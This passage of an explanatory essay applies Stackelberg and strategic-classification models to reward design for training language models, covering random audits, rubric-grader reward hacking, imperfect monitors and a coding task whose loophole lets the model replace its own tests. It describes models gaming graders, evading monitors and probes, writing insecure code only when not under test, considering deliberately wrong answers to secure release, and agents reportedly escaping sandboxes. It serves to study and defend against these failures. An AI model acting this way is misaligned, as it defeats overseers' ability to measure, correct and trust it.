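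A small error in estimating the rule can change many verdicts. In the earlier six-person example, a threshold of 6 classified everyone correctly because the qualified person at 4.5 moved up to 6. If that person believes the threshold is 5.9, they stop at 5.9 and Jury wrongly rejects them. The estimate still agreed with the real rule on all six original scores, because none was between 5.9 and 6.

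The direction of the error matters too. If scores between those of the six were possible, everyone who starts between 4 and 6 would lose their acceptance with an estimate of 5.9, because they would stop just short of the threshold. With an estimate of 6.1, only those who start between 4 and 4.1 would lose theirs, because they would wrongly conclude that the threshold was out of reach.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping the rule secret can only turn acceptances into rejections. This helps the bank if most of the people it now rejects are unqualified. Suppose Jury had set the threshold at 4.5, which lets in the unqualified person at 3. If that person believes the threshold is 4.4, they move only that far and are rejected, which removes Jury's only error. So secrecy can partly make up for a threshold that is too low.

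Secrecy must increase the error rate if the share of people whose verdicts it changes is more than twice the published classifier's error rate. Even if secrecy corrected every error the published classifier makes, those corrections would account for less than half of the changed verdicts, and the rest would be new errors.

In a simulation with normally distributed scores, hiding the rule raised the classifier's error rate by about 50 percentage points when people saw very few examples. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once they saw around 100 examples, although their estimates of the rule already seemed nearly perfect at about 30 examples. On 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, Ghalme and colleagues found an increase of about 9 points with small samples and about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 examples. Applicants with few social connections are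 likely to suffer most, because they have fewer decisions to learn from.

These comparisons keep the classifier the same. A bank that knew how people would estimate its rule could design for those estimates, and Ghalme and colleagues show that it could learn a nearly optimal classifier from enough data. But a bank that hides its rule usually can't predict how people will respond. The designer of an evaluator faces a similar problem when a strict rule works only if the policy adapts to it. For example, the rule that rewarded only checkable working did badly under moderate training because the policy had not yet learned to show its working. If a rule rewards something worth having, the designer should want the policy to learn the rule quickly.

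### Revealing part of the rule

A designer can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models people who share a prior probability for each classifier that might be in use. The designer has already fixed the classifier and announces a set of classifiers that must include the real one. For instance, a lender might say that it ignores collateral. People rule out every classifier outside the set, then choose the features that maximise their chance of acceptance minus the cost of changing.

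In one of their examples, an unqualified applicant starts at 0 and a qualified applicant at 0.4. Each applicant's utility is 1 if accepted and 0 otherwise, minus the distance moved. The true threshold is 0.5, but both applicants believe it is 0.1 with probability 20%, 0.5 with probability 10% and 0.7 with probability 70%.

| Announcement | Unqualified applicant at 0 | Qualified applicant at 0.4 |
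|---|---|---|
| "The threshold is 0.5" | Moves to 0.5, accepted | Moves to 0.5, accepted |
| Nothing | Moves to 0.7, accepted | Moves to 0.7, accepted |
| "The threshold is 0.1 or 0.5" | Moves to 0.1, rejected | Moves to 0.5, accepted |

After the last announcement, both applicants think a threshold of 0.1 is twice as likely as 0.5. The unqualified applicant expects a payoff of 0.57 from moving to 0.1 and 0.50 from moving to 0.5, so they stop at 0.1. The qualified applicant is already above 0.1 and will give up 0.1 of payoff to reach 0.5, where acceptance is certain.

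The announcement is true, but it works by misleading people about which threshold is more likely. It also helps only because the designer can't use a threshold above 0.7. A published threshold of 1.2 would separate the two applicants just as well, though the qualified one would then have to expend 0.8 units of effort instead of 0.1.

Finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary priors, but Cohen and colleagues give efficient methods for uniform ones. They also show that when people differ on a single score and the threshold is at least as high as the true standard, full publication wrongly rejects the fewest qualified people. In the same setting, silence never lets in more unqualified people than full publication does, and a partial announcement sometimes lets in fewer than either.

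Little of this seems to carry over to training. A policy that stopped at 0.1 would get no reward, and further training would shift it towards responses that earn one. The model better fits a company preparing for somebody else's benchmark, because the company has to act on its beliefs about what the benchmark will contain.

Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse that case in *Strategic Evaluation*. Their follower is a model developer, and the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead scores the model on one task drawn at random from a private set, the developer maximises average performance over the tasks it thinks the set might contain, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

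This incentive weakens as results reveal what the evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues bound the resulting loss by 4B × m/(m + F), where m is the number of tasks revealed, F is the number that exist and B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. Since the loss can't exceed B, the bound is uninformative once m reaches a third of F. If there are 400 tasks and each round reveals eight, this happens after 17 rounds. To restore the incentive, the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that its benchmark lacks.

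### Committing to a random choice

A leader can also publish the probability of each of its actions and hide only the outcome of the draw. Conitzer describes an efficient way to find the best probabilities. For each possible reply by the follower, the leader finds the probabilities that maximise its own payoff while making that reply a best response. It then picks the probabilities that give the highest payoff overall.

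In the earlier game with rows Up and Down, the leader can earn at most 1 if the follower replies Left and at most 2.5 if it replies Right. The method therefore gives the nearly even split between Up and Down that makes Right the follower's best response.

The advantage disappears if the follower sees the outcome of the draw before replying. It then plays Left after Up and Right after Down, so an even split gives the leader a payoff of 1 half the time and 2 the other half. The average is 1.5, which is worse than the 2 it gets by always playing Down. In general, a leader whose draws are visible can't do better than its best single action, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The leader's draws are visible in the game of Pásztor and colleagues, so this limit applies there.

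If a developer picks one of five graders at random and uses it for a whole training run, the policy will adapt to that grader, which in effect reveals the choice. The same is true if something in the prompt indicates which grader will score the response. To keep the choice hidden, the developer has to pick a grader at random for each response, independently of anything the policy can see.

### Why random graders act like their average

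Even a hidden draw may achieve nothing. Suppose that grader g scores each response with probability p_g. The policy's objective is

Σ p_g E[s_g(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[Σ p_g s_g(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The right-hand side is the objective under a fixed rule that gives every response its average score across the graders. The two objectives are identical, so they have the same best response. The developer in Truong and colleagues' paper behaves the same way when it maximises its expected score on a randomly chosen task.

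In the earlier ensemble example, suppose the developer picks one of the three reward models at random for each response. The exploit then scores higher on average than the honest answer, as it does under the mean, although it would score lower under the minimum. Random selection saves computing because only one model has to score each response, but it makes the scores noisier.

The argument assumes that only average scores affect training. Some methods instead sample several responses and train on whichever scores highest. Random grading can change what these methods learn, because it favours responses that happen to be graded leniently.

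Randomising the pass mark can also help a designer who can give only pass/fail verdicts. If the mark is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 8, an answer's chance of passing rises steadily from 0 at 6 points to 1 at 8. The policy then gains from any improvement in that range, whereas a fixed mark of 8 rewards an improvement only if it brings the answer up to 8. A designer who can give partial credit can get the same effect without randomising.

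### Random audits

Randomising is most useful when a reliable check is too expensive to run on every response. Suppose a gamed response gains 1 point if the developer doesn't audit it and loses 4 if the developer does, while an honest response gets 0. If the developer audits a share p of responses, gaming earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

Gaming lowers the policy's expected score once the audit probability p is above 0.2. The averaging argument still applies, since a fixed rule that gave every gamed response 1 − 5p points would have the same effect. But to use that rule, the developer would have to identify every gamed response, rather than only the gamed ones among those it audits.

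Under a KL penalty, gaming changes gradually as audits become more frequent. If the reference policy games 1% of the time and β is 0.2, the best responses are as follows.

| Share of responses audited | Average score for gaming | Gamed responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 20% | 0 | 1% |
| 30% | −0.5 | 0.08% |

At an audit rate of 20%, training makes gaming neither more nor less common. The calculation also assumes that an audit always detects gaming. If audits detect it only half the time, the developer has to audit more than 40% of responses to reduce gaming. If they detect it less than 20% of the time, a penalty of 4 isn't enough even if the developer audits every response.

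A larger penalty allows fewer audits. With a penalty of 99, auditing just over 1% of responses is enough in theory. At that rate, however, the first 50 gamed responses have about a 60% chance of all escaping an audit, and in that case training will have reinforced every one of them. More frequent audits with a moderate penalty are probably safer.

The developer also has to keep auditing after gaming has become rare. By then most audits find nothing and seem like a waste of money, but if they stop while training continues, gaming will again increase the policy's expected reward. The leader who committed to Down faced a similar temptation to switch once the follower had chosen Right.

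### Telling a test from real use

Audits work as calculated only if the policy can't tell which responses the developer will check. Suppose the developer audits 30% of responses, but the policy can recognise half of the audited cases. The other 85% of cases look alike, and the chance of an audit among them is 15/85, or about 18%. Gaming therefore raises the policy's expected reward in all of them. Raising the audit rate to 35% would bring that chance to 21%, and gaming would again lower the expected reward.

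Suppose instead that the policy recognises half of the cases that the developer won't audit. If it games only in those, which make up 35% of all cases, the audits will find no gaming, and the developer may conclude that the policy is honest.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) examines the same problem in pre-release testing. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses if it never writes insecure code in the tests. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once released. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a fixed 1% of tasks, passing every test would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

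A strategic assistant would adjust its behaviour to the tests. If it can always recognise them, it can write secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards, so passing shows nothing about its intentions. If it can't tell tests from real use at all, it has to choose one probability p of writing insecure code in both. Suppose it values only the insecure code it writes after release. It then maximises

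(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it will write insecure code about ten times. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the company's suspicion only from 50% to about 27%. The tests still limit the damage, since an assistant with no tests to pass would write insecure code in all 10,000 uses.

The result depends heavily on what the assistant values. Under Kovařík and colleagues' formula, if the assistant valued secure work after release even a thousandth as much as insecure work, it would never write insecure code. A company could hardly measure an AI's preferences that precisely, so the calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating risk.

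Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes sees conclusive evidence of whether it is in a test. If such evidence is common in real use, the assistant may do best to write secure code until it sees proof that it is in real use. It will pass every test, however many the company adds. If the evidence is common in tests and rare in real use, its absence suggests real use, and the assistant may write insecure code whenever it sees none. The company can catch this assistant because some tests will also lack evidence, and adding tests can raise the chance of catching it.

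A model doesn't need to reason about tests to behave in this way. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers checked the replication rates of simulated organisms in particular episodes, to keep high rates from evolving. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes. Kovařík and colleagues also report that Claude 3.7, a language model made by Anthropic, considered giving wrong answers on a biology test because a high score would have blocked its release. It then reasoned that the situation was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly.

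Kovařík and colleagues suggest making tests harder to recognise by building more realistic ones or by restricting real use to inputs that resemble the tests. A developer could also wait until the model has responded to real cases and then choose some at random to audit, so that nothing in the input can reveal which ones will be checked. This method finds a bad response only after it has been used, so it suits tasks where a single failure does limited harm. Auditing also deters only what the auditor can recognise. Kovařík and colleagues point out that if a misaligned AI can do some harm with no risk of detection, it will always prefer that to full compliance, and no number of tests will reveal it.

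## Testing and correcting the evaluator

Designers choose a scoring rule partly by predicting how a policy will respond to it, and those predictions are often wrong. Once training begins, designers can use the policy's actual responses to find and correct the rule's errors.

### Comparing rules by fresh responses

In the earlier example with six people, a threshold of 4.5 led to one error, because the unqualified person at 3 moved up to 4.5. Suppose Jury sees only the scores people end up with, and later learns who was qualified. A qualified and an unqualified person are now both at 4.5, so any threshold applied to these scores gets at least one of the six wrong. If Jury had published a threshold of 6, people would have responded differently and it would have made no errors, but from these scores it might conclude that it couldn't have done better.

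Ordinary regret compares a learner's losses with those of the best fixed rule on the same data. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, use Stackelberg regret instead, which lets the followers respond afresh to the alternative rule:

Σₜ L(x̂ₜ(wₜ), hₜ, wₜ) − min over w of Σₜ L(x̂ₜ(w), hₜ, w)

Here wₜ is the rule in round t, hₜ is the follower's true label, L is the loss, and x̂ₜ(w) is what that follower would submit under rule w. If Jury kept the threshold of 4.5 for 100 rounds of the six-person game, its ordinary regret would be zero and its Stackelberg regret would be 100 errors.

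A developer makes Jury's mistake by adopting a new reward model because it ranks saved responses better than the old one does. To compare the two fairly, the developer has to train a policy against each reward model.

Dong and colleagues show how a leader can keep Stackelberg regret low without knowing followers' costs of manipulating their features. In each round, the leader publishes a linear classifier, a follower submits altered features, and the leader then learns the true label. The leader never sees the original features or the cost function, and both can vary between followers. A follower's payoff is its score minus its manipulation cost, which is closer to reward training than a payoff that depends only on whether the follower is accepted.

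The method works if the leader's loss is convex in the weights w, because a convex loss has no poor local minima. Dong and colleagues prove convexity for two standard losses when the follower's cost depends only on the change in features, is convex, and grows faster than linearly with the size of the change. For example, if a change v costs (k/2)‖v‖², the follower changes its features by w/k and raises its score by ‖w‖²/k. If the cost were only proportional to the size of the change, some followers would gain by moving without limit.

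They also assume that only followers with a negative label, such as spammers, change their features, arguing that a good spam filter shouldn't depend on legitimate senders gaming it too. The assumption also keeps the loss convex. Without it, a higher score for altered features could correct an error, and the loss might not be convex. The assumption fits reward training badly, because the designer wants good responses to change as well.

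Because the leader can't calculate how a strategic follower would respond to a slightly different rule, it has to experiment. With a single weight v, it publishes v + δ or v − δ at random and observes the loss. It divides the loss by δ if it went up and by −δ if it went down. On average, this gives

(L(v + δ) − L(v − δ))/2δ

which approximates the slope, and the leader then moves v downhill. Single estimates are very noisy. If the loss is 0.50 at v + 0.1 and 0.46 at v − 0.1, the two possible estimates are 5.0 and −4.6, although the slope is only 0.2. For followers who don't alter their features, the leader can calculate the slope directly, so it learns faster when there are many of them.

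*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) gives the resulting regret as proportional to √d × T^(3/4) for d features and T rounds. The average regret per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. In reward training, one round means training a policy until it has adapted and then judging its responses by some trusted method. No developer could adjust every parameter of a reward model this way, but the method might suit one or two settings, such as the number of points deducted for length.

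### Followers who look ahead

Dong and colleagues assume that each follower cares only about the current round. A follower who expects to return may do better by misleading the leader. Suppose a buyer values a product at 0.8 and the seller asks 0.5, so the buyer would gain 0.3 by buying. If refusing would lead the seller to charge 0.2 from then on, a buyer who refuses gives up 0.3 now and gains an extra 0.3 in every later round.

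Haghtalab and colleagues model this with a discount factor γ, so that a payoff t rounds from now is worth γᵗ times as much as the same payoff today. With γ at 0.9, the buyer's later gains are worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so refusing is worthwhile. If the seller doesn't act on any refusal for 70 rounds, the gains are worth about 0.002, so the buyer accepts the price of 0.5.

The same reasoning applies in general. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the leader waits D rounds before using what it has observed, everything a follower can gain later is worth at most

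γᴰ/(1 − γ)

No rational follower will give up more than this now. To keep the sacrifice below ε, Haghtalab and colleagues set

D = T_γ × ln(T_γ/ε), where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ)

rounded up to a whole number. With ε at 0.01, this is 70 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 922 if γ is 0.99. The leader also needs a learning method that tolerates slightly dishonest responses. For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues run D copies of Dong and colleagues' method in rotation, so that each copy sees only every Dth follower. With a somewhat stronger condition on costs, this multiplies regret by about T_γ^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. That is a factor of 1.8 when γ is 0.9 and 3.2 when it is 0.99.

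Reacting more slowly therefore helps the leader keep its position, much as leaving a spam filter unchanged does. A developer could slow the reaction by collecting evidence over a long period and revising the evaluator in batches. But a known exploit continues to earn reward until the next revision, and no practical delay is long enough to protect the leader's position against a follower that values the distant future almost as much as the present.

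Haghtalab and colleagues study agents in general and present no evidence about trained AI policies. An experiment would need an evaluator that changes in response to the policy's behaviour to show that a policy accepts lower scores in order to shape later rules. The rubric and coding experiments described below used fixed evaluators, so their policies had nothing to gain by holding back. In the earlier biology example, Claude 3.7 reasoned about accepting a lower score to shape later rules, but it still answered correctly. A developer who finds unexpectedly low scores shortly before a planned revision to the evaluator could check whether the policy scores higher when its prompt does not mention the revision.

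### Training a policy to find the evaluator's errors

Training policies to search for an evaluator's errors is faster than waiting for a policy to exploit them. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) take this approach. Their evaluator is an ensemble of five preference models, each of which reads two responses and predicts the probability that raters prefer the first. They want comparisons on which raters clearly favour one response and the ensemble's average favours the other. Checking this during the search would require asking raters, so they use the variance of the five predictions as a stand-in. Predictions of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.128, while five identical predictions have a variance of zero.

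The search is a game between two policies. The leader π writes a response y to a prompt x. The follower ω sees both and writes an alternative y′ to make the models disagree as much as possible. The leader tries to write responses for which no alternative causes much disagreement. With a KL penalty on each player, the objective is

min over π, max over ω of E[Var(x, y, y′)] + τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref) − τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref)

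where τ_L and τ_F are the weights of the two penalties. The equilibrium has the same exponential form as the earlier best response to a KL penalty:

ω*(y′ | x, y) = ω_ref(y′ | x, y) exp(Var(x, y, y′)/τ_F) / Z_F(x, y)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(−V(x, y)/τ_L) / Z_L(x)

Z_F and Z_L make the probabilities add up to 1. V(x, y) = τ_F ln Z_F(x, y) is the most the follower can achieve against y after subtracting its penalty.

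For example, suppose the leader initially writes A or B with equal probability, and the follower has two alternatives to each, which are also equally likely at first. The alternatives to A produce disagreement of 0 and 1 on a rescaled measure, and the alternatives to B both produce 0.2. With both penalty weights at 0.5, the follower chooses the more divisive alternative to A 88% of the time. V is 0.72 for A and 0.2 for B, so the leader reduces its use of A from 50% to 26%.

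The leader has to anticipate how the follower will respond, so Formenti and colleagues let the follower learn faster. They prove that a tabular version of their algorithm converges to the equilibrium, and use a neural version for language models.

In the experiments, a language model stood in for human raters. Formenti and colleagues first used 37,614 comparisons that the ensemble had not seen to check whether disagreement among its members predicts error. The ensemble was 92.0% accurate on the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance and 59.4% on the tenth with the highest. So disagreement does predict error, but the highest-variance tenth contained only about a sixth of all errors.

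They then compared the trained policies with the untrained ones. "High disagreement" here means a variance that only a tenth of the untrained policies' comparisons reach.

| Share of comparisons | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Ensemble wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 9.6% |

The trained policies produced about twice as many high-disagreement comparisons that the ensemble misjudged as the untrained policies did. But the ensemble made fewer errors overall on the trained policies' comparisons, as Formenti and colleagues acknowledge. About 30% of the trained policies' high-disagreement comparisons were errors, compared with roughly 44% for the untrained policies, a figure inferred from the table. So a developer might find more errors per judgement by generating many ordinary comparisons and sending raters those with the most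 disagreement, which matters if human judgements are the main expense. The trained policies could still be worth using if they find errors that ordinary sampling misses, but the experiments don't establish this.

Formenti and colleagues also say that it remains to be shown whether correcting these errors makes the evaluator more robust. Their method can't find an error on which all five models agree. If each gives a response a 90% chance of being preferred and the true figure is 20%, the variance is zero and the follower gets no reward for exposing the mistake. The leader may even favour such responses, because its objective rewards agreement whether or not the models are right. As with ensembles used for scoring, people have to judge some comparisons on which the models agree.

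### Testing a grader that uses a rubric

Held-out evaluators can sometimes reveal errors that the training evaluator can't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use held-out evaluators to separate a grader's errors from omissions in its rubric. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader credits. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three held-out evaluators, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

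Before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the judges on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on about 92% in both fields. During training with the weak grader, its scores rose sharply, but the judges' scores improved much less and levelled off. During training with the strong grader, its scores stayed close to the judges' scores.

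Mahmoud and colleagues measure gaming by the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they find the criteria that the grader credits now but didn't credit at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three judges reject.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
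| Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't gaming more often. If the policy earns 50 valid new credits and 32 invalid ones, the rate is 39%. If it later earns 17 valid credits and the same 32 invalid ones, the rate is 65%. Other evidence suggests that quality did suffer. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader kept improving until the end.

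Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 invalid credits from the four main runs. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the response implied or left out. In the other 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions across the three categories. A designer could address the largest category by splitting criteria with several parts into separate ones, without changing the grader.

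Running three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how probable the same responses would be without the rubric. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. It is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's responses without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

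In all four runs, this gap followed the judges' scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the judges' scores, whereas the training grader's scores kept rising until the end or nearly the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. But the judges' scores came from the same rubrics, so the gap probably can't reveal a quality that a rubric leaves out.

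To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the judges compare the trained policy with the original model, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

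The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to verifying correctness or penalising unwanted content. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational and ran each configuration only once.

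These results also show how a held-out test can share a flaw with the evaluator it is meant to check. HealthBench scores rose throughout the strong-grader run, even though the judges preferred the original model when they had no rubric. HealthBench also puts about 76% of its weight on including things. Its rubrics could reveal the weak grader's mistakes, but were much less suited to showing how bloat made answers worse.

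Policies can also fool held-out judges directly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. The policies learned to write responses that fooled the held-out judge as well. A designer should therefore have people read some responses, including some that every automated judge rates highly.

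### Penalties, screening and imperfect monitors

Once developers know of an exploit, they can add a monitor that looks for it. Coding experiments with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, show how well this works when the monitor makes mistakes. The model had to solve programming problems, and a function called `run_tests()` checked its answers. To simulate a design mistake, the environment let the model define its own version of that function. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

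Before training, the model tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of responses. During training, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, it gave wrong answers that passed only its own tests 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers compared two main remedies. A penalty deducts points from responses that the monitor flags, and screening leaves those responses out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept the exploit rate near 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. In both cases, the model became better at programming than one trained without the loophole.

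Screening was slightly weaker because it removed only wrong answers that relied on the loophole. Correct answers that also replaced the tests still earned reward, so the behaviour became more common. Developers should probably penalise any attempt to replace the tests, even when the answer is correct.

A monitor that was wrong 10% of the time provided less protection. With a penalty, one of three runs learned the exploit. A wrong answer normally scored 0.5 for correct formatting. If it replaced the tests, it scored 3.5 when the monitor missed it and 0.5 when the monitor caught it, for an average of

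0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

The exploit therefore still scored higher than an ordinary wrong answer. The penalty was 3 points, and by the same arithmetic a penalty of just over 3.33 would have removed the advantage. If the monitor caught only 70% of cases, the penalty would have to be about 4.3. But larger penalties do more harm when the monitor flags an honest answer.

A monitor's overall accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would work. A probe that read the model's internal activations was only about 80% accurate during training, but using it as a penalty kept the exploit rate at 0%. A language model judge was right only about half the time. As a penalty, it still offered some protection because it caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits, but it also flagged many honest answers, and the model being trained learned less programming. When the judge was used for screening, the trained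 model learned the exploit in two of three runs.

In the runs where the policy learned the exploit despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In one run, responses grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. In another, the model added more unnecessary comments and misleading explanations to its code, which may have helped it get past the probe. With so few runs, these results only suggest that policies learned to evade the monitors. They fit the Stackelberg model, in which a monitor that affects the reward is part of the scoring rule, so training also favors outputs that exploit the monitor's errors.

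The researchers also tried inoculation prompting. They told the model during training that using the loophole was acceptable, then removed that instruction after training to try to stop the behaviour from carrying over to normal use. Results varied widely between runs, and the most protective prompt also reduced programming ability the most.

### Signs of gaming and how to respond

Together, these experiments suggest several warning signs. None is conclusive on its own, and each points to a different correction.

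| Sign | Probable cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The training score keeps rising while held-out judges' scores under the same rubric level off | The grader credits responses that don't meet the criteria | Stop or return to an earlier checkpoint, use a stronger grader and split criteria with several parts |
| Judges prefer the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it | The rubric leaves out something important | Add criteria for errors, irrelevance and excessive length, and give them real weight |
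| The self-internalization gap stops closing | The policy has stopped learning what the rubric asks for | Consider stopping, after checking a sample of responses |
| A monitor misses more exploits as training continues | The policy has moved towards cases that the monitor judges badly | Retrain the monitor on the missed cases and check for changes in length or style |
| Exploits still score more on average than honest failures | The monitor misses too many, or the penalty is too small | Improve detection or raise the penalty |
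| Correct answers also tamper with the tests | Training rewards the habit along with the answer | Close the loophole and penalise the attempt |
| Preference models disagree more about the policy's new responses | The responses are unlike the evaluator's training data | Collect human judgements of those responses |

Correcting the evaluator doesn't undo what the policy has already learned, so it is safer to restart training from a checkpoint that rarely used the exploit. The developer should then train a policy against the corrected rule and look for new exploits. It is better to do several runs, because in the coding experiments the same remedy could succeed in one run and fail in another.

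A designer can test whether the warning signs work by planting a known flaw in the evaluator. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for this and an automated system for detecting when a policy exploits the flaw. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment with eight planted biases, in which policies exploited six after between 68 and 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. A trial of 200 steps could therefore miss a flaw that a policy would exploit later in training. An auditing agent that knew nothing about the judge flagged all six runs in which a policy exploited a bias, but this result doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

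### When the policy acts on the evaluator itself

The Stackelberg models in strategic classification let followers change their own features but not the classifier. A school applicant, for example, can buy books but can't edit the admissions threshold. The model that replaced run_tests() in effect edited the threshold. According to Formenti and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's incident report, AI agents pursuing a high evaluation score escaped their isolated environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

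The mathematics can describe this case, but it helps the designer much less. Let s(x, y) be the rule the designer intended and s̃(x, y) the score that reaches the training algorithm. They are equal for ordinary responses, but a response that replaces the tests gets full marks under s̃ whatever its score under s. Training still moves the policy towards its best response to s̃, and a KL penalty still limits how far it moves. But the designer controls only s, so raising the pass mark or improving the criteria does not change the score that training receives for a response that replaces the tests.

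Designers therefore have to protect the evaluator as well as choose the rule. For a coding task, they can run the tests in a separate process that the submitted program can't alter, and store the results where the policy can't access them. They can also give the policy only the network connections and permissions the task requires, and record any attempt to exceed them. These measures make s̃ match s again, so the results about choosing s apply.

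Developers can also use institutional design, replacing a single grader with procedures like those of a legal system, in which separate bodies check one another. One argument for this is that developers sometimes set impossible tasks by accident, for example by leaving out a file that the policy needs. Gaming is then the only way to earn reward. Letting the policy appeal against a faulty task or grader gives it a legitimate alternative and alerts the developer to the fault.

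Rewarding every appeal would encourage false ones. The developer could instead require the policy to supply evidence that a second evaluator can check, and to state the probability p that its appeal will succeed. The policy would then lose (p − 1)² points if the appeal succeeded and p² if it failed, a penalty known as the Brier score. If the true chance is 30%, the policy loses 0.21 points on average by stating 30% and 0.57 by stating 90%, so it would lose more points by exaggerating. The developer would also have to check some cases in which the policy didn't appeal, because otherwise the policy could avoid any loss by never appealing.

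The same design adds a confession stage after each task, in which the policy reports any gaming. The reward for an accurate confession must be separate from the reward for the task, or the policy might learn to game in ways that are easy to confess. A first evaluator, which can consult a record of past exploits, independently looks for gaming. A second evaluator with more computing time investigates when the confession and the first evaluator's findings disagree, audits some cases in which they agree, and refers the hardest cases to people.

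In one sense, this is still a game with a single leader, because the developer commits to a set of procedures that together determine the reward, and the policy adapts to them. If all the evaluators overlook the same exploit, training can still find it. The institutional design differs from strategic classification mainly in that appeals and confessions give the policy a reason to report faults the leader doesn't know about. In strategic classification, the leader learns about followers only from what they submit to be judged.

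Parts of this design have precedents, but the whole is a proposal, and experiments would have to show whether its benefits justify the added complexity. Each new evaluator is also another system a policy might tamper with. A policy that could alter the records or forge the second evaluator's verdict would defeat every stage at once, so the procedures can't be more secure than the computers that run them.
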